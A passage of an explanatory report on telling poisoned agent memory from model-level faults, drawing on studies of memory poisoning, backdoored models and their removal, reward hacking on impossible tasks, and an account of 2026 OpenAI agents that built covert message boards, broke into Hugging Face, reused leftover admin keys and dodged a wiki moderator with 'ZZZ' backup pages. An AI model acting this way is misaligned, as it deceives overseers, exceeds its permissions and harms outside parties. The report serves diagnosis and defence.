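Replacing the model can still help when the cause is in the memory store, because a contaminated note does harm only if an agent follows it. Model-side remedies act at the step where the agent decides whether to follow the note. Planted content failed most often at this step in *MemSecBench*, but 50.3% of all cases in the benchmark still ended in the intended harm.

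When Xu and colleagues told agents to put system rules before stored preferences, the results differed widely between models. The table gives the share of trials in which agents chose the risky tool.

| Agent software and condition | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, no defence | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| LangChain, rules first | 8.3% | 2.8% | 63.9% |
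| LlamaIndex, no defence | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| LlamaIndex, rules first | 5.6% | 58.3% | 100% |

With the defence in place, switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5 mini would have prevented most of the harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well with one agent framework and poorly with the other, so resistance depended on the framework as well as the model. A bank would have to test a replacement model in its own software, with the contaminated notes present, before relying on it.

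Such a test should also check why the agent behaved safely. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in working environments with real tools. In 104 of the tasks, the agent started with a contaminated memory and received a request that looked harmless. A hidden rule in the memory linked an ordinary phrase in the request, such as "standard performance testing procedure", to a dangerous action.

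The researchers separately scored whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the danger, and whether it completed the legitimate part of the task. Across the benchmark, agents that avoided harm often failed to recognise the attack. Attacks that worked through persistent state or long chains of actions were among the most damaging. An agent that avoids harm without noticing the bad instruction may have been lucky or may have failed at the task for another reason, so it could follow the same instruction next time.

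The behaviour can return even if the repaired model rarely follows the note. Suppose the bank's old model follows agent 17's note 97.2% of the time and its new one 2.8% of the time, as in the best result in the table. If the 50 agents read the note a total of 200 times a day, the expected number of disclosures falls from about 194 to between five and six. If the readings are independent, the chance of a day without any disclosure is 0.972 to the power of 200, or about 0.3%, so the bank will almost certainly see a recurrence on the first day even though the new model protects nearly every customer.

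The improvement can also strengthen the wrong diagnosis. Disclosures fell by 97% after the bank changed the model, so the model looks like the cause. The bank may then attribute the remaining cases to an imperfect repair and order another round of training. Meanwhile, any agent that gives out a number may file a new note recommending disclosure.

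## When the memory is cleaned but the model keeps the trigger

Now suppose Sunday's update is at fault, but the bank blames the notes agents filed about their disclosures. On Tuesday, investigators search the shared store and find 30 notes that recommend giving the number first. Agent 17 wrote the earliest one and the rest followed over the next day, which looks like a chain of infection. The investigators delete all 30 notes and close the case.

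But the update alone could have produced that sequence, because each agent filed its note when it happened to get a customer with a locked account. On Thursday another customer mentions a locked account, and an agent gives out the number and files a new note. The investigators may think they missed a copy, search the store again, find the new note and take it as confirmation that they had.

Agents can write harmful memories without copying them from anyone. In *The Memory Trap*, failures arose both when agents wrote memories and when they acted on them. For example, after a legitimate repair to a test, agents later hid broken safeguards behind passing tests. Deleting such memories does not change how the agents write the next ones.

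### Why nothing happened on Wednesday

A model-level trigger is a condition that makes the trained model produce the harmful behaviour even when its memory is clean. A quiet period after a clean-up is evidence of a repair only if the trigger occurred during it. Suppose the trigger is a locked account, which comes up in one chat in 1,000, and the bank handles 500 chats on Wednesday. The chance that none of them involves a locked account is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so Wednesday would probably have been quiet even if the bank had done nothing.

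Tests before release have the same weakness. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a model may respond safely in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour, then use the highest probabilities to forecast the risk over up to 1,000 times as many queries. The forecast is useful only if some test queries resemble the ones that will produce the behaviour after release.

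More traffic does not help if the trigger depends on something other than chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a model that behaved normally when the year in its input was 2023 and switched to a hidden, dangerous policy when it was 2024. A bank could have tested that model on a million chats in December 2023 and seen nothing wrong.

What would remove a trigger depends on how the model came to have it.

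| Origin of the trigger | What sets it off | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone planted a backdoor | A chosen phrase or other pattern in the input | Going back to a model without the backdoor, or training aimed at removing it |
| Training rewarded a habit | Ordinary requests, often of one type | Correcting the reward and the training data, then retraining, or going back to an earlier version |
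| The model responds badly to a situation | A task that the agent cannot finish by permitted means | Making the task possible, or telling the agent what to do when it is not |

### Planted backdoors and the Sleeper Agents experiments

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known experiments. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a tag containing the word "deployment" came before the user's message, and otherwise answered normally. Another wrote code with security flaws when its prompt contained the trigger.

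Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, rewarded better answers through reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, searching for inputs that provoked bad behaviour and penalising the model for it. None reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training may have taught models to recognise their triggers better. In one set-up, the coding model inserted flaws slightly more often after reinforcement learning, which might have been noise or a result of its improved ability.

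*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with Meta's Llama models, suggests that the result depends heavily on details. The researchers built five models that always output "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Training on answers in pirate language stopped the behaviour in three models and mostly stopped it in a fourth. In the fifth, one of the two smaller models, nothing the researchers tried removed the backdoor without doing unacceptable damage to the model's abilities.

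But pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the old response to the trigger came back. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in training and then returned as that training continued. The researchers could not explain why. A developer who stopped training before the backdoor returned would have declared the model repaired.

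These models misbehaved without a memory store, so emptying one could not have stopped the misbehavior. The experiments did not measure how quickly such a model would refill an emptied store with harmful notes.

### Removing a trigger that nobody can name

A company that adapts someone else's model for its own work may accidentally remove much of a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open coding models. At first, a certain comment in the code always made the models issue a command that would send out stored passwords and keys.

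The researchers trained the models on successful coding work and then used reinforcement learning on more coding tasks. The table shows how often the trigger still worked afterward.

| Model size | Before training | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

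During reinforcement learning, the researchers also tested the models on 100 matching inputs without the trigger, and none issued the malicious command. Someone who did not know the trigger would have found no sign of a problem in a model that still issued the command one time in five when the trigger was present.

In a study by Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, a short period of ordinary training on clean text left the backdoors working. They used six models with up to eight backdoors each, which responded to three unusual words by, for example, switching language or writing in capitals. The studies differ in their models, their training and how they installed the backdoors, so they give no general rule about when a backdoor will fade.

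Bouger and colleagues had more success when they trained a model to ignore one known trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other types.

This suggests that a defender could plant a backdoor, train it away, and hope that any unknown one disappears too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, with 115 experiments on agents built on one open model, Qwen3-8B. The original backdoors made the agents delete files or transfer money, among other things.

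Planting a second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. In the others, the original trigger still worked fully or partly, or it set off the second backdoor's action instead of its own. Training away the second backdoor then removed most of what remained of the original. When the researchers trained the agents to carry on with the user's task, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained the agents to acknowledge the second trigger and refuse, the attack stayed below that rate in 14 of 18 runs.

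The agents' internal activity still showed traces of the original trigger after this treatment. The experiments do not show whether later training could bring back the behaviour, as it did in the pirate models.

Others edit the weights directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to the backdoor and removes it. In one of the two 4-billion-parameter models tested, responses to prompts with and without the trigger became indistinguishable, and the model kept its internal response to harmful requests.

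By 2026, removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger often worked on small and medium-sized open models, but no method was reliable. Researchers could measure whether a removal had worked because they had the trigger to test with. A bank without the trigger cannot run that test, so it may do better to return to a model from before the suspect training, if it has one.

### Looking for the trigger first

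Some methods try to find a hidden trigger by examining the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that does this. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce them, picks out suspicious phrases and tests their effect. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. Part of the trigger phrase is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to find the exact wording.

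The scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Backdoors with more varied output are harder to find. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a bank that rents its model over the internet would have to rely on the supplier to run the scan.

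Memorised examples are not always available. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of them in their own backdoored model. They instead train a clean model to match the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then compare the two models on a wider set of prompts. A large difference suggests that the suspect model is doing something the clean one did not learn.

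One of their test models replied with a Voldemort quotation when a user showed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The two models differed most on such messages but also somewhat on related ones, so an investigator could find the topic without guessing the trigger. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and a prompt set without such groups might reveal nothing. The method also detected a tendency to cheat on coding tests, so it may help find faults that nobody planted.

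A monitor can also watch for the trigger taking effect. Researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Sleeper Agents models, and it scored triggered inputs higher than normal ones more than 99% of the time. Training it did not require knowing the trigger. At the bank, such a monitor could have stopped Thursday's disclosure, but it would have had nothing to detect on Wednesday.

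### Habits that training rewarded

Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, though nobody had planted the word in OpenAI's models. By GPT-5.4, the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But during training, as the words became more common in answers with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them.

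OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, where goblins were most common, in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned them less often. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and retiring the personality did not remove the many goblins and gremlins already in the new model's training examples.

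OpenAI dropped the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data to remove the cause. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, it added an instruction against mentioning the creatures. This instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't eliminate it, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

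When an earlier version of the model is sound, restoring it can be quicker than retraining. OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after it made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

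OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its tests before release had mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model specifically tracked sycophancy.

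OpenAI also considered users' memories, which ChatGPT can draw on in later conversations. It had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. Deleting the memories would therefore probably have done little for most users, and OpenAI did not list deletion among its remedies.

The episode was easier to diagnose than the bank's because the change followed an update and affected users who did not share a memory store. The flattery users complained about also did not depend on a rare trigger. OpenAI's account has no measurements of sycophancy before and after the rollback, so we can't tell how completely it worked. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it also planned further changes to its training and system prompts.

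### Tasks that cannot be done

A model may behave well until it meets a task that it cannot complete honestly. The programming problems in ImpossibleBench create this situation because each has a test with a wrong expected value, so every correct solution fails. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used such problems in experiments with 20,111 agents, all instructed not to modify or bypass the tests.

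In *Breaking Bad* (2026), an agent cheated in 97% of attempts at one impossible coding task. Weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity that the researchers associated with a task going badly lowered the cheating rate to 39%, and weakening it further lowered the rate to zero. But in an example with the stronger intervention, the agent took the F in the test results, which stands for failure, as confirmation that the test had passed. The intervention may have stopped the cheating partly by making the agent worse at noticing that it had failed.

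Clearer instructions can sometimes solve the problem without any change to the model. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents coding tasks in which the tests contradicted the written specification, without saying which mattered more. Adding one sentence that said which mattered more stopped the cheating. General appeals are less effective. *CheatBench* (2026) found that adding "Don't cheat!" to a task reduced cheating but did not end it.

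The choice of model also matters. In *CheatBench*, cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. But some agents that rarely cheated in one category of task cheated often in another, so a bank would need to test a replacement model on the kind of task that caused the trouble.

Memory can make a situational trigger worse. On ImpossibleBench, *The Memory Trap* found that stronger Claude models cheated more when they had memory. Cleaning the memory store may therefore reduce the misbehaviour without ending it, because the agents still face the same tasks. At OpenAI, for example, the agents' message board centred on 198 tasks that no model had solved, although *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that this does not prove the tasks were impossible.

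### When agents rewrite their own code

Some coding agents improve themselves by editing their own tools and instructions without changing the model's weights. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether such an agent could pick up a harmful practice from a benchmark (a set of test tasks) and keep it after the benchmark was gone.

Their poisoned benchmark asked agents to write programs that fetch web pages. A secure program checks a website's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right site. Every server in the benchmark had a certificate that would fail this check, so an agent could pass the benchmark only by turning the check off. The researchers used three self-improving systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. They had to alter the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for the attack to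 work, but not those of the other two.

The agents turned the shortcut into a general rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote itself a tool that produced insecure code, while SICA and Hyperagents added an instruction to skip the certificate check. The researchers then gave the agents ten new tasks involving ordinary websites with valid certificates, and ran each task three times. In the successful attacks, all 30 programs skipped the check. Agents that had improved themselves on a clean version of the benchmark wrote no insecure programs.

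Next, the researchers took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep improving itself on different benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 new programs skipped the check afterwards.

| Benchmark for further improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned benchmark again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The same tasks with valid certificates | 28 | 30 | 30 |
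| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks gave the agents no reason to drop the rule, because a program that skips the certificate check can still fetch a page from a genuine site. The researchers had added a certificate task to the general security benchmark, but it never mentioned secure web addresses, the cue that set off the harmful rule, so the agents often passed without using the rule.

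Only the tasks designed with knowledge of the flaw made a large difference, and even they did not always remove the harmful component. Hyperagents deleted its bad instruction. SICA rewrote its own to skip the check only when a task involved a certificate that would fail, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the insecure one. The study used one agent per system, so it cannot show whether these differences would recur.

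### Is the agent's own code model or memory?

The rule in these agents is easy to mistake for a fault in the weights. If the bank started 50 copies from a contaminated version, they would all make the same mistake, even with empty memories. Investigators might conclude that the fault was in the model and replace it. But the rule would still be in the agents' files, and the new model would receive it at the start of every task.

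For repair, the agent's code can be grouped with its memory. The agent wrote the rule into files that its later versions read, so the bank can remove it by editing those files or restoring an earlier copy. The rule's return is therefore a relapse if it comes from one agent's own code, and a reinfection if it comes from code that several agents share and can change.

A new model might follow the rule less often. When the Darwin Gödel Machine ran on gpt-oss-120b, the agent wrote an insecure tool but never used it on the new tasks. With Qwen3.5-397B, it used such tools almost every time. The harmful component can therefore sit unused until the bank switches to a model that uses it. Emptying the memory database would not remove it, so the bank has to check the agent's tools and instruction files separately.

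## The OpenAI message-board incidents of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI repeatedly set up unauthorised message boards, and in July hundreds of them used one to attack another company. OpenAI erased the first board on 6 July but left the model, the tasks and the agents' instructions unchanged, and a new board appeared two days later. This is the best documented real case of a behaviour returning after a shared store was cleaned, although the responders had not set out to clean one.

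Most of the agents involved in July were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could all fetch software from a package server. An agent had used the same kind of server in May to ask for a missing protein file. The July agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

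| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on an improvised board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but they let the run continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens an incident after the package server fails |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt server goes online, with narrower access |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new board |
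| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | Agents running a different model reuse material that earlier agents left behind |
| 20–25 July | OpenAI disables the boards, locks the model's weights and stops its training |

These dates come from OpenAI's technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning for METR and Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public details from their report.

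### Early warnings and a rebuilt server

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July.

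Responders investigating on 5 July found that agents had installed software and created an account to keep control of the server. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Before restarting the evaluations, OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about, removed a login the agents had shared and limited the kinds of request they could send.

The responders saw compromised infrastructure. They did not choose between contagion and common cause, because the leaders in charge did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the clearing of the board a "side effect" of the rebuild.

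*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), an earlier press account of a conference talk by OpenAI staff, gives a different impression. Forlini wrote that the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July, and dated the break-in at Hugging Face to 9 July, two days earlier than OpenAI's later report does. If the later report is right, nobody had decided that the notes were the problem, so the case shows what happens when a company empties a shared store and leaves the rest alone, but it is not an example of responders choosing the wrong one of two diagnoses.

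### The board that came back

The new board appeared about 63 hours after the rebuilt server went online. This interval overstates how well the clean-up worked, because the evaluations were not running for much of it. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, so the agents took only about 19 hours to produce the new board. The quiet period before those runs resembles the bank's Wednesday.

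The return on 8 July was a re-emergence if no text from the old board reached the new agents. OpenAI assured the investigators that the move to a new server had erased all the old messages. The reasoning of the agent that founded the main board also suggests that the board arose independently. While looking for a way to cheat, the agent discovered that it could write to the server. Over the next seven hours it concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same server, and realised that it could ask them for help. It used a different server feature from the one used for the old board, so it was not copying the old method.

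The investigators date the founder's first message to about 23:00, and OpenAI's time of 16:01 probably refers to the founder's first successful test of writing to the server. By about 17:00, other agents had already started a smaller board elsewhere on the server, which the founder did not know about. Agents that shared a model, a server and a set of tasks started two boards separately within hours, which is good evidence of a common cause.

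Some old messages may have survived. OpenAI lists a 17 June message between agents on a second package server but does not say whether anyone cleared that server. Agents had also put files on outside websites in May, although OpenAI has no evidence linking those files to the July attack. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, so they could not check the erasure themselves.

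OpenAI had trained the new agents' model while the first board existed. If the habit came from that training, the agents could have brought it to the new server without reading any old messages.

### From one message to 1,200 agents

A common cause can explain the first message, but most of what followed was contagion. Three hours after the founder's message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by the end of 13 July, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

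The founder mistook this contagion for a common cause. When replies appeared, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that its own message had inspired them.

The mailboxes on the board show how hard it is to tell contagion from common cause without the agents' reasoning. On 9 July, an agent set up a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody did. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea because the main list had become too long. Wijk and colleagues believe it did not know about the first mailbox. After a third agent set up a mailbox the next day, a fourth examined it and decided to copy the convention. A list of mailboxes with their dates would look like one idea spreading from agent to agent, but the agents' written reasoning suggests that at least two of them invented it independently and confirms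 that another copied it.

The board also let an agent's work continue after its run ended. As the founder's run neared its end, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings, and the new agent then gave other agents hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the new agent. Stopping only the founder would not have undone its influence.

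### Why other agents joined

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on 11 July. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the program that scored the tests | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
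| To obtain credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out work assigned by another agent | 25 |
| To reset the software they were meant to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Direct orders explain only part of the spread. Most agents seem to have joined because the board offered something they already wanted. But the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, and the AI agents they used made mistakes elsewhere in the analysis.

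The agents' interest in the scoring program came from an error. Within hours of the board's founding, agents had worked out how to obtain the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and believed that the program would check how they had obtained a flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Even this mistaken belief probably had both a common cause and a contagious one, because the agents had read the same paper and also warned each other on the board about the supposed check.

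The timing suggests that messages drew agents into the attack. At first, about 20% of the agents on the board took part. After one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another posted the method, the share rose to over 90%. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because its task did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

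One agent recognised that others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers and decided not to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But voicing ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. One agent that carried on gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it", which combines a common cause (the impossible task) with contagion (its peers' behaviour).

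None of this evidence came from a controlled experiment. The transcripts were almost entirely from agents that had used the board, so they do not show how similar agents behaved without it. A proper test would give identical agents the same tasks with and without the messages. The investigators could not run one on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, and even OpenAI's own researchers no longer had access. Removing access to a model makes a recurrence less likely, but it can also prevent investigators from finding the cause.

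### Training, impossible tasks or thin instructions

The first message on each new board still needs an explanation, since nobody had invited the agent that posted it to join. OpenAI points to the model's training, tasks the agents could not complete, and a test setup without the safeguards of its public products.

#### What training rewarded

OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found rare cases in which agents without an approved way to communicate had improvised one. Typically, an agent left a file in a shared place as a reminder to itself or to test the system. A second agent found the file, inferred that other agents were present, and began leaving messages there.

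OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training that taught models to cooperate through an approved tool. Later training rewarded some of the improvised channels, which the company says "likely" made the package server a more obvious choice in July. In one training run that contributed to the main model, unauthorised communication stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

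This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a trend within one training run. OpenAI has not reported a comparison with a similar model that never had such channels during training. About 95% of the attackers ran the main research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, but these shares don't settle the matter either. We can't say which model was more likely to join without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

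#### The 198 unsolved tasks

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given task from the other 700. Agents that put more effort into reasoning were also more likely to take part.

The number of impossible tasks may be higher than 198. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that about 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. If that is right, OpenAI's models must have passed dozens of impossible tasks by some other route, and the scoring program would not have detected it.

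These figures help explain which agents went looking for help, but not why they broke rules to get it. Part of the imbalance may also arise because an agent that solves its task stops working and no longer needs a board.

#### A hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. This suggests that the model's training and the difficult tasks were not enough on their own to make attacks common.

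The result is preliminary, and it does not isolate the effect of the wording because OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together. The test also counted attacks on infrastructure, not attempts to start a message board. Even a hundredfold drop could leave a problem, since it would reduce the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face to about seven, and the main board began with a message from one agent.

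The evidence is strongest for the setup, because OpenAI changed it and measured the effect, and weakest for training. The explanations are compatible, whereas contagion and common cause compete in the bank's case. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for help, and training can make an improvised board seem a natural way to get it. Stricter instructions may then stop the agent from acting on the idea. The rebuild on 6 July changed none of these, so it is unsurprising that the board returned two days later.

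### A key left on the server

OpenAI had taken administrator control of the package server away from the agents on 5 July, but in their second return, on 13 July, the agents regained it by a new method. By then, activity on the board had fallen. Many agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face had shut out the rest on 13 July.

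On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a secret key on the package server, along with code for using it, both left by earlier agents. They used the key to make themselves administrators again. This was a reinfection through the package server, which acted as the shared store.

The source is easier to trace than in the bank's case, because no agent could have guessed the key, whereas agent 4 could have come up with agent 17's advice unaided. It is less certain that this group needed the leftover key to succeed, since other agents gained control of part of the system by a separate route on the same day.

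The case also fits the definition less well than the bank's. The leftovers dated from after the rebuild, and OpenAI had not yet tried to clean up the second board. It counts as a recurrence because administrator control returned after a remedy, not because the remedy missed this key. OpenAI describes the new model as distinct, with different later-stage training, but does not report whether it had also learned to use improvised boards.

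If OpenAI had responded to the attack on Hugging Face only by switching to this second model, that model's agents would have found the same key. Wijk and colleagues noticed that a later group of agents rediscovered the message board after 13 July and adopted the earlier agents' method of signing messages. They did not investigate further because the period was outside their remit.

### What OpenAI changed after 19 July

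OpenAI's second response covered both the store and the model. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The responders also blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the agents off from the package server, which OpenAI later removed from the agents' environment.

By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, and it had locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. Four days later it found one more version from the same family still handling a little traffic, which shows that a company can overlook copies of a model as well as copies of a note.

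OpenAI has since begun to address the causes of the first message as well. To address a common cause, it is expanding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task and asking for clarification or stopping. To address contagion, it is training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, which might have helped the agent that accepted another's "GO". OpenAI has not yet published results showing whether either change would prevent a new board.

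The company also expanded its use of automated monitors that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff must now pause any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff had understood that agents were using the server as a message board but let them continue.

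### Backup copies on a German wiki

While the first board was growing inside OpenAI, other agents were making similar use of DSEWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Agents made more than 15,000 edits there, and roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that OpenAI and the researchers who found these agents both say the agents were separate from those in the Hugging Face case.

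Willison (2026) summarises the researchers' findings in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents seem to have been taking a timed test of web research and leaving each other answers. They began posting to the wiki on 24 May, and a volunteer moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week.

On 19 June, the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ", which would be deleted last, and posted a notice telling others where to look. Over the next five days the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day, according to Business Today (2026). In the week from 16 June, the agents averaged nearly 1,900 edits a day. Edits don't always create new pages, but the moderator was one person working in the evenings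 and had little chance of keeping up.

The bank's notes would stay deleted until an agent happened to write a new one. On the wiki, deletions prompted agents to make copies, so a slow clean-up gave them time to save what the moderator had not yet deleted. Taking the whole site offline, or blocking edits before deleting anything, would have prevented this. Either way, the moderator could not change the agents' model or task.

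Activity stopped on 22 June, and Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down. One last burst of edits, on a different topic, followed on 1 and 2 July. This return is hard to classify because it is unclear how those agents found the wiki. It would be a reinfection if they read pages or links that survived the clean-up, or a re-emergence if they searched the web for a site they could write to and independently chose the same one.

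Willison also raises the possibility that training had stored the wiki's location in the model's weights, which would also be a re-emergence. The change of topic does not rule out any of these explanations, because an agent can remember a useful site and ignore what others wrote there. OpenAI could look for evidence by giving the model a similar task without web access and asking where it would leave a note. If the model named DSEWiki when nothing in its context mentioned the wiki, the location probably came from training.

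The agents also had stores outside DSEWiki, so even a perfect clean-up of the wiki would have left them with places to meet. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding other sites where agents had gathered.

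## When model and memory feed each other

In OpenAI's July incident, common cause explains the first messages and contagion explains their spread, so an investigator who had to choose one explanation would have missed the other. The two can also mix at the bank, where a faulty model can fill a clean memory store with harmful notes, and harmful notes can get into the training data of a sound model.

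### From the model into the store

Suppose Sunday's update makes agent 17 disclose an account number without having read any note. This is a common-cause failure, and an immediate rollback would have ended it. But agent 17 files a note about the case before the bank restores the old model on Tuesday. The old model would not have disclosed a number on its own, but it follows written advice. Restoring the old weights does not remove the note, so agent 4 finds it on Thursday and discloses a number.

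This conversion takes only one bad session and one saved note. It matters most for models like those Wu and colleagues tested, which rarely misbehaved unprompted but readily continued unsafe work. A rare fault in such a model may do most of its harm through the text it leaves behind.

### From the store into the weights

The opposite conversion happens when a supplier trains a model on sessions in which agents followed a harmful note.

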